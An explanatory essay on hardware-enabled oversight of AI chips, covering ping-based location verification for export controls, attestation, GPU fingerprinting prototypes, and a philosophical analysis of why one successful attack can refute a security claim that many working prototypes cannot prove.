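# What working prototypes and successful attacks prove about hardware-based AI oversight

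## AI chips, the oversight built into them, and two kinds of demonstration

Hardware-based AI oversight uses the chips that train and run AI systems to check or limit what people do with them. For example, a chip might give a distant regulator proof that it is in the country its buyer named, or that it is running a particular program. Engineers have built working prototypes of some of these functions, which supporters of the idea cite. Critics cite attacks in which security researchers have defeated several of the chip features these functions rely on.

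AI chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which do the huge volume of arithmetic that modern AI needs. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual reasons for starting with them. A chip is a physical object that only one owner can hold at a time, whereas anyone can copy data or an algorithm and send it abroad. A handful of companies, nearly all in the United States or friendly countries, make the most advanced chips. Nvidia dominates design and Taiwan's TSMC dominates fabrication. As of 2023, high-end AI chips for data centres also made up less than 0.00025 percent of the world's chip output, so a rule about them would affect very little else.

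### Export controls and international agreements

Export control is the most pressing use of hardware-based oversight. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. But exporters and officials have no reliable way of knowing who holds a chip after export, according to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security. The paper describes one smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China. US prosecutors alleged in 2026 that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro had staged dummy servers with serial-number stickers for an inspection after the real ones had gone to China. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald,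 2026) uses the case to show what a physical inspection can miss. One estimate, quoted in Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?*, is that smugglers got more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The figure is rough because researchers have to extrapolate from the smuggling that was detected.

Malaysia turns up often in these accounts. The US senator Tom Cotton (2025) called it "a high-risk transshipment point" in a letter to the Commerce Department, and proposed it as a good place to test technical safeguards on chips. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, says in The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) that the Malaysian authorities are struggling to enforce the American rules because they lack proper records of chip customers.

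Verifying international agreements is a more distant use. If governments agreed to limit the development of dangerous AI systems, each would want to know that the others were complying. O'Gara and colleagues point to the risk of a security dilemma, in which a party that suspects its rivals of cheating races ahead for fear of falling behind. Reliable evidence of compliance would weaken that motive. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists chip location tracking as a possible tool, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest that export controls offer a chance to test such tools before a treaty has to depend on them.

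These tools are called hardware-enabled mechanisms. They are functions, built into an AI chip or server or run on it, that report or limit how or where someone uses it. Similar mechanisms are already in use. On an iPhone, CNAS notes, one blocks unauthorised applications, and Google uses another to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. For AI chips, researchers have proposed mechanisms that report a chip's location or the amount of computing a training run used, cap the number of chips an owner can link together at high speed, or shut a chip down when its licence runs out. Some of these would need new hardware, but O'Gara and colleagues point out that others might need only an update to the firmware, the low-level software that controls a device, because current chips already have useful security features.

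### Attestation and trusted execution environments

Most of the proposals rely on attestation, a chip's signed statement about its identity or the software it runs, which a remote party can check. The manufacturer gives each chip its own secret cryptographic key at the factory and keeps a record of the matching public key. To check a chip, a verifier sends it a new random number, which the chip signs with its secret key. If the verifier is checking software, the chip also signs a short digital fingerprint of the program it has loaded. The verifier then tests the signature against the public key. If the signature is valid, the reply came from something that holds the secret key, and it is not a recording of an earlier reply because the random number is new.

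The signature therefore proves only that the signer has the key. A verifier must also assume that the key is still inside the original chip, and Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that an adversary with physical access might be able to extract it.

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor, meant to keep code and data safe from the machine's other software. According to RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, the processor encrypts data before storing them in memory and decrypts them only when a computation needs them, so they should stay confidential even if an intruder controls the operating system. An outside inspector could use a process called attestation to request a signed statement containing a fingerprint of the program running in the protected area. If the fingerprint matches that of an agreed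 program, perhaps one that measures how much computing a training run uses, the inspector can accept the program's report without seeing the company's model or data.

In ordinary cloud computing, a customer uses a trusted execution environment on a machine owned by an established company with a reputation to lose. But a regulator who suspects smuggling has to rely on a machine owned by the suspect, who can open the case. CNAS notes that manufacturers do not typically design commercial mechanisms to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware, and says these mechanisms would need considerable strengthening.

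### How a timed reply limits a chip's location

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, favours ping-based location verification over satellite positioning. The study reports that GPS signals do not reliably reach the inside of a data centre, and that researchers have faked them with equipment costing about $200. Ping-based verification, also called delay-based, narrows down where a chip could be by timing its signed reply to a server at a known place. It is one way to carry out the location checks on exported AI chips that the Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require.

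Erich Grunewald, one of the researchers behind the idea, explained it in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* with a chip that is "supposed to be in Malaysia". A trusted computer, known as a landmark server, stands at a known address, say in Kuala Lumpur. The server sends the chip a random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number and sends it back. The server stops the clock and checks the signature, so that it knows both which chip replied and how long the exchange took. The chip's greatest possible distance follows from the time:

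*d* ≤ *v* × *t* ÷ 2

Here *d* is the distance between server and chip, *v* is the signal's speed and *t* is the round-trip time. The formula divides by two because the signal covers the distance twice.

Suppose the reply arrives after 20 milliseconds. Nothing travels faster than light in a vacuum, which covers about 6,000 km in that time. The signal has to go to the chip and back, so the chip is at most 3,000 km away. Most long-distance internet traffic travels through optical fibre, where light moves at roughly two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. For a signal sent through fibre, the limit is about 2,000 km.

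A 20-millisecond reply from the Malaysian chip rules out Shenzhen, about 2,500 km from Kuala Lumpur, if the signal went by fibre, but not if it might have travelled faster. The Chinese island of Hainan, about 1,900 km from Kuala Lumpur, is within range in both cases. To exclude Hainan at the speed of light in a vacuum, the server would need a reply within about 12 milliseconds, which a chip in Kuala Lumpur should manage on a good connection. A 5-millisecond reply would put the chip within 750 km, which excludes all of China but includes Singapore and much of Sumatra. The check can therefore show that the chip is not in China, which is what an export-control officer most wants to know, without showing that it is in Malaysia.

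IAPS worked through a comparable case using real network measurements and a landmark server in Osaka. It calculated distance from the one-way time, which is half the round trip. The round trip to a data centre in Tokyo averages about 9.3 milliseconds, which at fibre speed puts the chip within 933 km and makes a location in China implausible. The round trip from Shanghai is about 48.5 milliseconds. That puts the limit at 4,848 km, which would give an investigator reason to look further. But if signals are assumed to travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, the limit for the Tokyo chip grows to 1,400 km, and Shanghai is slightly closer to Osaka than that. Based on some experiments with real ping times, IAPS thought this stricter assumption might fail to clear a properly located chip in more than half of cases. Adding servers closer to the chips would help.

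A slow reply proves little about a chip's location, because distance is only one of many causes of delay. Internet traffic waits in queues and takes detours. IAPS gives the example of a message from Moscow to New York that travels about 11,050 km to cover a distance of 7,500 km. It also reports an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than the average between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far from Seoul. At fibre speed, the formula gives a limit of 35,600 km for a 356-millisecond round trip. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so such a reply rules out no location. An owner can also delay a reply on purpose. Avellar and Grunewald note that a chip in a crate or a warehouse cannot reply at all, so the method cannot detect diversion before the chip goes into service.

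A fast reply proves much more, since no owner can make a signal travel faster than light. The proof still depends on the secret key being in the chip it identifies, and on the landmark server being where the regulator thinks it is and reporting its timings accurately. Using the 2,000 km figure instead of the 3,000 km one also assumes that the signal had no faster route than fibre. Some published methods estimate a chip's position from typical internet delays, which is more precise, but the estimate can be wrong if the owner has a better connection than the designers expected.

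*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compared the available ways of locating chips and judged ping-based checks and physical inspections the most feasible. It also found "significant shortcomings" in location checks and said that they had received too little attention.

### Claims, attackers and demonstrations

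Suppose a regulator adopts the Kuala Lumpur check and its designers say it is secure. That statement is hard to test until they say who might try to cheat. A *security claim* here means a claim that no attacker of a stated kind can defeat a mechanism. For the Malaysian chip, the claim might be that no shell company can move the chip to China and still pass the check. The *threat model* is the stated list of attackers the claim covers, with their access, money and skill. It would have to specify, for instance, whether the shell company only controls the network connection or can also open the chip in a laboratory.

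IAPS borrows a scale with three levels of attacker. Minimally adversarial ones, such as US technology companies, spend little on cheating and badly want to avoid discovery. Covertly adversarial ones, such as international shell companies, will spend substantial sums but still hope to stay hidden. Openly adversarial ones, such as hostile states and their intelligence agencies, spend heavily and do not care whether they are discovered. IAPS expected even an imperfect location check to deter minimally adversarial attackers and probably covertly adversarial ones, but for a hostile state it would mainly add cost and some risk of being caught. Whether a security claim about the same software is true could therefore depend on who owns the Malaysian chip. Treaty verification is harder than much of export control because the party under inspection may be a state.

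A *prototype*, or proof of concept, is a working version built to show that a mechanism can function. For example, engineers might put the location software on one chip in a Kuala Lumpur data centre and record signed replies in 5 milliseconds. In this example, the owner cooperates and nobody tries to cheat. Researchers have already made a rudimentary prototype of this kind for Nvidia's H100 chip.

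An *attack demonstration* is a test in which someone makes a mechanism fail to do what its designers claimed. Here, the testers might run the chip in Shenzhen, with official permission, and get the Kuala Lumpur server to record it as outside China. The testers may be independent researchers or a *red team*, a group that a developer or regulator asks to find a system's weaknesses by trying to defeat it.

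A successful attack can be more conclusive about security than a working prototype. If the designers claim that no shell company can defeat the check, one successful attack using only the access, money and skill available to a shell company refutes the claim, however many times the check has worked before. A working prototype shows that the mechanism can work under the test conditions. It doesn't show whether a shell company could defeat it, and neither do more successful runs with a cooperative owner.

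## Why one counterexample can refute what many successes cannot prove

### The two claims in logical form

A security claim covers every attack that the attackers in the threat model could carry out. Call that set of attacks *T*. The claim then has this form:

*For every attack* a *in* T*, the mechanism holds against* a*.*

Engineers with a working prototype can support only a much smaller claim:

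*There are conditions in which the mechanism works.*

Logicians call the first kind of claim universal and the second existential. Suppose testers find one attack in *T* that defeats the mechanism. If the universal claim were true, the mechanism would have withstood that attack, so the claim is false. This inference is called modus tollens: if P implies Q, and Q is false, then P is false. Earlier successes don't change this conclusion, because the claim allowed no exceptions.

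A mechanism that has withstood a thousand attacks may still fail against the next one. Those successes would prove that it withstands everything in *T* only if the testers had tried everything in *T*. Testers can try all 1,000 combinations of a three-digit padlock, but a threat model lists only the attackers, and nobody can list everything they might try.

The philosopher Karl Popper built an account of science on this asymmetry. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), he observed that universal statements are "never derivable from singular statements, but can be contradicted by singular statements". A singular statement reports what happened at one place and time. Popper concluded that a theory counts as scientific if experience could refute it, since experience can never fully verify it.

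Around 1970 the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made the same point about software when he said that testing can show that a program has bugs, but never that it has none. Böhme (2024), in *Guarantees in Security*, describes security as a universal claim and says that testing supports only existential ones. His example is Suricata, a program that detects intruders on a network. Its developers spent years fuzzing it (running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs). Then someone reading the code carefully found a one-line division by zero that an attacker could have used to disable it.

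Successful tests can still provide evidence, but some provide much stronger evidence than others. In *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* (2017), Herley and van Oorschot borrow the philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of a severe test, which a claim would be unlikely to pass unless it were true. By this standard, the signed replies from the prototype in Kuala Lumpur are very weak evidence of security. Nobody cheated, so a check with no protection against cheating would have passed just as easily.

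### Why security requirements accumulate

In *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016), Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, used this asymmetry to criticise how experts justify security measures. The paper starts from the fact that calling something secure means predicting that no bad outcome will happen. A theft shows that a bank account was insecure, but a year without one may mean either that the password is good or only that nobody has guessed it yet. Herley had used a six-character, lower-case password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but that does not disprove the claim that someone will eventually guess it.

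To claim that a protective measure is *sufficient* is to claim that every system with it is secure, so one successful attack on such a system refutes the claim. To claim that the measure is *necessary* is to claim that every system without it is insecure. No observation can refute this second claim, because a critic would have to show that some system without the measure is secure, and nobody can observe that a system is secure.

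Location checks could run into the same problem. An adviser might tell a regulator that no location check is secure unless the chip has a tamper-resistant case. If a company then operated chips without such cases for five years and nobody caught it or its customers cheating, the adviser could still reply that smugglers had not yet tried, or that they had been too clever to be caught. If the adviser had instead claimed that a tamper-resistant case was enough to make the check secure, one successful attack on a chip in such a case would have refuted the claim.

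Herley concludes that security requirements can only "ratchet upward". A new attack, or even an imagined one, can justify adding a measure, but no observation can justify removing one. Mistaken requirements therefore stay in place, and there is no good way to rank requirements by importance. Together, the requirements can even become impossible to meet. For example, experts tell people to use a different strong password for every account. Someone with 100 accounts and random 40-bit passwords would have to memorise 4,525 bits, which is about as hard as memorising the first 1,362 digits of pi.

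One solution Herley considers is to define security as meeting a list of goals. Testers can then observe whether a mechanism meets the goals, and whether it could still meet them without a particular measure. But the problem returns when someone asks whether these were the right goals. An attack from an unexpected direction can show that the list was missing a goal, whereas nothing can show that a listed goal was unnecessary.

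Designers could also try to prove that a bad outcome cannot happen, but any such proof needs assumptions about attackers. If the designers wrongly assume that attackers cannot do something, a successful attack will expose the error, but no event will expose the opposite error of assuming that attackers can do something they cannot.

The more modest claim that a measure "improves security" is hardly easier to test. If people who use the measure fare no better than people who don't, its supporters can say that it is a backup that matters only when other defenses fail, or that the attack is rare. If the attack hits one user in a million each year, researchers might have to follow millions of users for several years to see any effect. Herley proposes stating in advance when the measure should make a visible difference. For example, an adviser could predict that a hired laboratory given one month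 will extract keys from fewer chips with tamper-resistant cases than without them, and a trial could prove that prediction wrong.

The ratchet is not quite as strict as Herley suggests, because many requirements rest on testable assumptions. In an example that Herley and van Oorschot describe, many organisations made their staff change passwords regularly, assuming that a new password would shut out anyone who had learned the old one. Zhang and colleagues found in 2010 that many of the new passwords were easy to guess from the old ones. This finding removed much of the reason for requiring changes, though it did not prove that anyone was secure without them. If a regulator writes down the reason for each requirement, others can later argue against that requirement.

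### What exactly an attack refutes

Herley and van Oorschot also complain that people who publish attacks often fail to state which hypothesis the attack tests. An attack on a system that experts already thought insecure adds little, but some attacks overturn a general belief. For instance, security researchers commonly assumed that keeping an attacker's code out of a computer would prevent malicious behaviour, until attacks showed that someone could misuse the legitimate code already there. Designers then had to rethink their defences.

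Even when the hypothesis is clear, an attack may not reveal what went wrong. A mechanism works only if several things are true together:

*If the design is sound, and the implementation follows it, and the assumptions hold, then the mechanism holds.*

When the mechanism fails, we can conclude only that at least one of the three conditions is false. Philosophers call this difficulty the Duhem–Quine thesis. If testers get a chip in Shenzhen past the Kuala Lumpur check, the formula for distance may be wrong, the server's software may have a bug, the secret key may no longer be only in the chip, or the server may not be where the regulator thinks it is. The testers may also have made a mistake, such as recording the wrong chip. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* notes that Popper accepted that, in practice, one conflicting observation is never enough to discard a theory,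 because the observation may itself be wrong.

The right response to an attack depends on which part failed. Böhme cites SHA-3, a standard method for computing the short digital fingerprints that attestation relies on. Its most widely used implementation contained a programming error that could let an attacker run code on the victim's machine. Cryptographers still regard the method as highly secure, so the remedy was to correct the program. With SSH, a system for logging in to distant computers, the fault was in a security proof's assumptions. Researchers broke a variant that others had proved secure, because the proof did not account for how real programs report errors. Herley and van Oorschot use the case to show how a correct proof can leave a real product open to attack.

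The designers of a broken mechanism may also try to rescue their claim by changing it. After the Shenzhen test, they could say that their threat model never included anyone so skilled. Popper admitted that logic alone cannot forbid such moves, and proposed a rule of method against them. In a later work, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wrote that "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand". For a chip mechanism, this means publishing the threat model before the test.

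The objection therefore limits what people can infer from an attack, but the security claim is still false. A regulator relies on the whole product, so an attack within the threat model refutes the claim about that product whichever part was at fault. A legislator deciding whether to abandon location checks altogether needs to know whether the fault lay in one company's software or in something every location check depends on.

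### Claims that a prototype can refute

The asymmetry can also work against critics of hardware-based oversight, because they make universal claims too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the law of conservation of energy, which implies that there is no perpetual motion machine. One working machine would refute the law. Similarly, if a critic claims that no existing AI chip can send a signed reply to a location server, one chip that does so proves the critic wrong. The rudimentary H100 prototype is evidence of this kind.

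Supporters can make existential claims that are very hard to refute. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the example of "unicorns exist", which nobody can definitively show to be false, since a unicorn may always be somewhere the searchers have not looked. The claim that a secure location check is possible is similarly hard to refute, because the next design might be secure even if critics have broken all the earlier ones.

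That last claim, that some design holds against every attack, combines both forms. Its denial is that for every design there is some attack that defeats it. Neither a prototype nor an attack can settle that dispute, as the last two rows of the table show. All five claims concern location checks, and the attack in the right-hand column is within the threat model.

| Claim | Effect of one working prototype | Effect of one successful attack |
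|---|---|---|
| This check works in some conditions | Proves it | None |
| Nobody can build such a check | Refutes it | None |
| This check withstands every attack in the threat model | Does not prove it | Refutes it |
| Some design withstands every attack in the threat model | Does not prove it | Does not refute it, since another design may hold |
| Every design falls to some attack in the threat model | Does not refute it, since the prototype may be breakable | Does not prove it |

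The asymmetry is therefore between kinds of claim, and either camp can end up making the kind that examples cannot prove. Proving the claims in the last two rows would require an argument that covers all attacks or all designs.

### What a proof can settle

Mathematicians routinely prove universal claims, and some cryptographers see proof as the answer to the limits of testing. Hugo Krawczyk, whom Herley and van Oorschot quote, argued that no measurement can show that attacks on a cryptographic scheme are infeasible, and that only reasoning about the scheme in a formal mathematical model can. Herley and van Oorschot reply that such a proof is about a mathematical object. People can investigate whether a real machine matches that model only by observation.

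The best-known illustration is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs can do. In 2013 Murray and colleagues published a proof that seL4 enforces its rules about which programs may obtain which information. Böhme calls it a milestone and reports that verifying 8,700 lines of code took 200,000 lines of proof. Unlike any number of tests, the proof covered every sequence of operations possible in the model.

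In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre, a flaw that affected most modern processors. To save time, a processor guesses which instructions it will need next and starts on them early. This can cause tiny timing differences that may let an attacker work out secret data. The model behind the seL4 proof did not include such timing. The theorem was still true of the model, but a computer running seL4 could leak information that the theorem seemed to protect. Böhme argues that to restore the guarantee, the seL4 team would have to state and prove further properties for every processor shortcut that could reveal a secret, including shortcuts not yet invented.

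Trusted execution environments have had similar trouble. Böhme describes how Bognar and colleagues studied two designs for small embedded processors, both with published security proofs. They identified nine assumptions behind the proofs and found a way to exploit each one. Such proofs are still useful because, as Herley and van Oorschot put it, a formal guarantee concentrates doubt on the assumptions. An inspector can then focus on those nine assumptions instead of the whole machine.

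Proofs of impossibility have the same limits. One such proof concerns tests in which a device proves its location by answering timed messages. Earlier researchers had designed several of these tests. According to *Position-Based Quantum Cryptography and the Garden-Hose Game* (2012), they can be proved secure against a single attacker, but several attackers working together can break them. In *Position Based Cryptography* (2009), Chandran, Goyal and colleagues proved that, under the standard assumptions, colluding attackers can pass any such test with none of them at the claimed position. The attack works because information can be copied, so attackers placed around the position can share the messages and together produce the right answers in time. No series of attacks could have established this result, which is the kind of claim in the table's last row.

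The theorem does not rule out ping-based location checks for AI chips, because it assumes that only a device's position identifies it. *Position-Based Quantum Cryptography* (Buhrman, Chandran and colleagues, 2010) distinguishes this from the case in which the device also shares a secret key with the verifiers. An AI chip is meant to hold such a key. As long as the key is only in the chip, accomplices cannot sign replies in its place, and the reply time still limits how far away the chip can be.

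Other researchers have looked for ways round the theorem by changing its remaining assumptions. Chandran and colleagues did so in the same paper, showing that secure positioning is possible if attackers can retain only a limited part of the information sent to them. Quantum physics offered another route, because an unknown quantum state cannot be copied perfectly. But Buhrman and colleagues found that attackers can defeat any quantum positioning scheme if they have prepared enough entanglement, a quantum link between particles held in different places. The team also proved that one simple scheme is secure against attackers with no entanglement. Such attackers pass a single round with a probability of at most about 0.89, so their chance of passing 100 rounds in a row is at most roughly 1 in 100,000.

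Physicists have since built such systems. Kavuri, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum Position Verification with Remote Untrusted Devices*, ran one with two verifiers 195 metres apart. Their security proof for the experiment covers only attackers who share very little entanglement. *Relativistic Position Verification with Coherent States* (2026) describes another, which located a device to within 75 metres. These distances are better suited to checking whether a device is in a particular building than whether it has crossed a national border.

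The impossibility result about entanglement also has an exception. In *Breaking the Bounded Entanglement Barrier for Quantum Position Verification*, Behera and Goyal (2026) noticed that the general attack works only if the verifiers might send their challenge at a finite number of moments, because the attackers use up some entanglement preparing for each one. If the challenge could come at any instant, no finite supply of entanglement would be enough. No real clock can divide time infinitely finely, so the impossibility result still applies in practice, but more precise clocks would force attackers to have more quantum storage without requiring much more of the honest parties.

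For AI chips, the most important assumption is that the key stays secret. Kavuri and colleagues note that cryptographic keys can protect ordinary positioning systems from deception, but that this protection fails if someone leaks the keys or clones the hardware. Suppose a smuggler extracts the key from the Malaysian chip and gives a copy to an accomplice in Kuala Lumpur. The servers can then no longer use the key to tell the chip from the accomplice, and under the assumptions of the 2009 theorem, no arrangement of servers and timed messages can restore the check.

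## What a working prototype shows

A proof can show that a location check depends on the chip keeping its key secret, but engineers still have to build a chip that does so or find something harder to copy than a key. Their first evidence of success is usually a prototype, which establishes only one of at least three things that "feasible" can mean. Supporters may then call the mechanism feasible. The Center for AI Safety's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, for example, lists working prototypes on Nvidia chips among its reasons for saying that ping-based checks "can be deployed at scale".

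### Buildable, resistant and deployable

A mechanism is *buildable* if engineers can make it work. It is *resistant* if it withstands the attackers in its threat model. It is *deployable* if it works on every chip that a rule covers, including older models and chips in badly connected data centres, at a cost that companies and regulators will accept.

A mechanism can have some of these properties and lack others. A serial-number sticker is easy to make and cheap enough to put on every chip, but US prosecutors say that the men in the Super Micro case put such stickers on dummy servers. A trusted guard beside every chip might be harder to fool, but no government could post millions of them. A prototype that nobody has attacked proves that a mechanism can be built, but not that it can resist attack. If the prototype ran on a handful of chips in one data centre, it also provides little evidence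 that the mechanism would work on the rest of the fleet.

Published ratings do not always separate these properties. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) uses earlier literature to sort 20 mechanisms, including export controls and physical inspections as well as functions built into chips, into four tiers: currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, and speculative. A mechanism counts as currently deployable if "functional prototypes or production systems exist". That puts a system with thousands of users in the same tier as one that has worked a few times for its inventors. Read literally, the definition would also make location checks currently deployable, because someone has made one work on an H100. Ansari nevertheless rated software location checks as near-term and versions with strong tamper resistance as still requiring research.

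Ansari does distinguish between cooperative and hostile conditions for some mechanisms. Researchers have built classifiers that recognise AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic, with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model. Ansari considers them deployable when the cloud customer cooperates, but only near-term when the customer might disguise the work, because nobody has systematically tested them against deliberate evasion. According to the taxonomy, a treaty would also depend most on some of the least mature mechanisms, such as meters on the chip that record how much computing it has done.

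Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of ping-based checks as high, by which they mean that even well-resourced organisations linked to a state would find the checks difficult to evade. They say that their ratings rest on judgement rather than testing, and they describe several ways to evade the checks. The H100 prototype they mention supports their view that location checks could be introduced within about a year, but not that the checks are difficult to evade.

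### From a paper design to a pilot

Evidence that a mechanism is buildable varies in strength. The table starts with the weakest kind.

| Evidence | What engineers have done | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Paper design | Worked out how the parts would fit together | Reasons to expect that the mechanism could work |
| Tested component | Built one part and measured it | That part works in the test conditions |
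| Integrated prototype | Made the parts work together | The parts are compatible |
| Pilot on live workloads | Run the mechanism on chips doing their normal work | The mechanism can coexist with ordinary use |

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, exist only as a design on paper. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing an AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, called a guarantee processor. This processor would sit between the AI chip and the outside world and monitor all data going in or out. For instance, it could count the computing used in a training run and sign a statement that the total was below an agreed limit, without revealing the exact figure or any details of the model. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret key. It could also permanently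 disable the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

Petrie and colleagues want the enclosure to withstand even determined states. They are "confident that some variant of this proposal is technically feasible", a claim that the failure of one version would not refute. However, they expect that early versions may have to compromise on security and on the complexity of the rules they can enforce. Checking all the traffic to and from an AI chip could also slow the chip down, and Ansari notes that the published literature has not yet addressed by how much.

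Even a careful estimate can be hard to judge until someone builds the part. In another design, Petrie proposed spreading thousands of small off-switches across an AI chip, each of which would stop part of the chip when its licence ran out. At 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 switches would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari thinks 40,000 may not be enough once designers add protection against physical attacks, judging by what such protection requires in smartcards and payment terminals. An engineer could test that objection by designing one fully protected switch and counting its transistors.

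A demonstration need not be very expensive. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) describes a gateway that would stop anyone from secretly sending results out of a cluster of AI chips. It estimates that developing a demonstration device would cost roughly as much as employing a small team.

### Recognising a chip by its hardware

Tee and Happel have tested a component that might help if a smuggler copies a chip's key. It relies on small manufacturing differences between chips of the same model instead of a key. A program makes a GPU's processing units race to read a shared counter and add one to it. The order in which they reach the counter varies from chip to chip, so it can serve as a fingerprint.

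The program also takes a number called a seed, which determines which threads race and how long each one waits. Before a chip went on sale, someone would record its fingerprints for many seeds. Later, a landmark server would send the chip one of these seeds, compare the answer with the record and time the reply. The server would use each seed only once, because otherwise the owner could move the chip and replay an old answer.

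Tee and Happel rented 24 Nvidia H200 chips through an online marketplace. They ran the program ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, for 480 runs in total. For each chip and seed, they used eight runs as recorded fingerprints and two as later checks, then repeated this with different splits and combined the results. A check succeeded if the closest recorded fingerprint came from the same chip. Checks using a single run succeeded 98.8 percent of the time, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 97.3 to 99.5 percent. When they used the better match from a pair of runs, the success rate rose to 100 percent, with a lower bound of 98.5 percent.

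This is a good result for a component. All 24 chips were the same model, so the program could succeed only by detecting differences between individual chips. But its task was easier than a landmark server's would be. Every fingerprint came from one of the 24 recorded chips, and the program only had to pick the closest match. A server would also have to recognise an answer that came from none of them, such as an unrecorded chip's. It would therefore need a rule for how close a match must be, and accepting the better of two runs would give an impostor two chances to satisfy that rule.

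Tee and Happel say the method needs testing on more chips and seeds. They have not yet established whether fingerprints stay the same throughout a chip's life, after transport or a restart, or across a range of temperatures. The method's security depends on two assumptions: that an owner cannot make the program run much faster, and that nobody can simulate the chip well enough to produce its answers without having it. Tee and Happel say testing these assumptions would probably take several rounds of red-team attacks, with improvements in between.

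The running time is a particular problem for location checks. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, and the server has to subtract this from the total reply time to find out how long the signal spent travelling. Tee and Happel warn that variation in the running time could hide a longer journey, but they do not estimate the size of the effect. A rough calculation, which is not theirs, suggests that it could be large. If the server can predict the running time only to within 1 percent, it has 29 milliseconds of uncertainty. At the speed of light in a vacuum, the resulting uncertainty in distance is:

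300,000 km per second × 0.029 seconds ÷ 2 = 4,350 km

A chip that should be in Kuala Lumpur could then be in Shenzhen, 2,500 km away, without its reply seeming late. To rule out Hainan, the server would have to predict the running time to within about 0.4 percent, even if the network added no delay of its own. An owner who made the program run 1 percent faster would gain the same 29 milliseconds. A fingerprint might therefore identify a chip very reliably but be of little use for locating it, unless the running time is much shorter or extremely predictable.

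### Prototypes that locate a chip

The H100 prototype combined the chip's cryptographic identity with timed replies. According to Transformer, the demonstration succeeded using servers from Google Cloud Run, a commercial hosting service, which suggests that a location network might not need its own machines. Neither Transformer nor Avellar and Grunewald name the people who built the prototype or give the number of chips, the distances to the servers or the reply times. The demonstration is therefore good evidence that an H100 can take part in a timed exchange, but these accounts do not show how precisely anyone could locate one.

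*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) describes a different prototype in much more detail. It lets a cloud customer check which GPU they have rented, and roughly where that GPU is, without relying on a manufacturer's key. It measures how long each of the GPU's processing units takes to reach different parts of memory, and uses the resulting map as a fingerprint. Alpay and Alpay tested their methods on five rented Nvidia GPUs from three generations. On one, the map barely changed during six hours of heavy use. Tee and Happel's method still needs tests of this kind, although six hours on one chip is weak evidence that a fingerprint would stay stable over years of service.

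The program also told two GPUs apart with 100 percent accuracy, the same figure that Tee and Happel reported for paired runs. However, the GPUs were different products, one with 170 processing units and the other with 188. The program did not use that difference, but a customer could have told them apart by counting the units. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that the test does not establish whether their method can distinguish two chips of the same model, and they cite earlier research on that question. A chip of the same model would be the obvious substitute for a smuggler to leave behind.

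To locate the GPUs, Alpay and Alpay used RIPE Atlas, a public network of devices that measure internet delays. They placed one GPU, a B200, within 44 km of the data centre where its provider said it was, and ruled out all 11 decoy locations. The nearest device received a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, which at fibre speed puts the GPU within 79 km of that device. A test of another GPU, in Sofia, used fewer measuring points, and the tightest limit on the GPU's distance from any of them was 3,168 km. That test ruled out nine distant cities, including New York and Mumbai, but not Reykjavik. Both tests relied on the same physics, but a regulator could not assume that a test would be as precise as the first in a country with few measuring points nearby.

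During the B200 test, one device reported a reply too fast for any signal to have travelled from the device's registered position. Alpay and Alpay attributed this to an error in the register and discarded the reading. The error was easy to find because they could compare the reading with those from 168 other devices. A regulator with only three or four landmark servers near a border might not find such an error as easily.

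The decoys in these tests were locations that Alpay and Alpay compared with the measured times. Nobody moved a GPU or tried to make one seem to be elsewhere, even though their threat model includes a provider who lies about location. The timed replies came from the host computer's network connection, while the fingerprint came from a separate program on the GPU. The certificate puts both results in one record, but the fast reply shows only that the host computer is nearby. Tee and Happel's design avoids this gap by making the fingerprint part of the timed reply, but its timing is much less precise. Alpay and Alpay state that their method is "not tamper-proof" and describe what it can do for cooperative hosts.

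### Location checks on working chips

Nvidia's location software could lead to a pilot on live workloads. Reuters (2025) reported in December that the company had built the software and demonstrated it privately, but had not yet released it. According to the version of the story in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, the software is part of an optional program that helps data-centre operators monitor the condition and inventory of their GPUs. It uses security features on the chips and estimates the chips' location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. An Nvidia official compared its accuracy to that of other internet-based location services.

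Nvidia planned to offer the feature first on its Blackwell chips, which have more security features for attestation than earlier generations. It was also looking at options for the older Hopper and Ampere chips. In 2026, Avellar and Grunewald still described the technology as under development.

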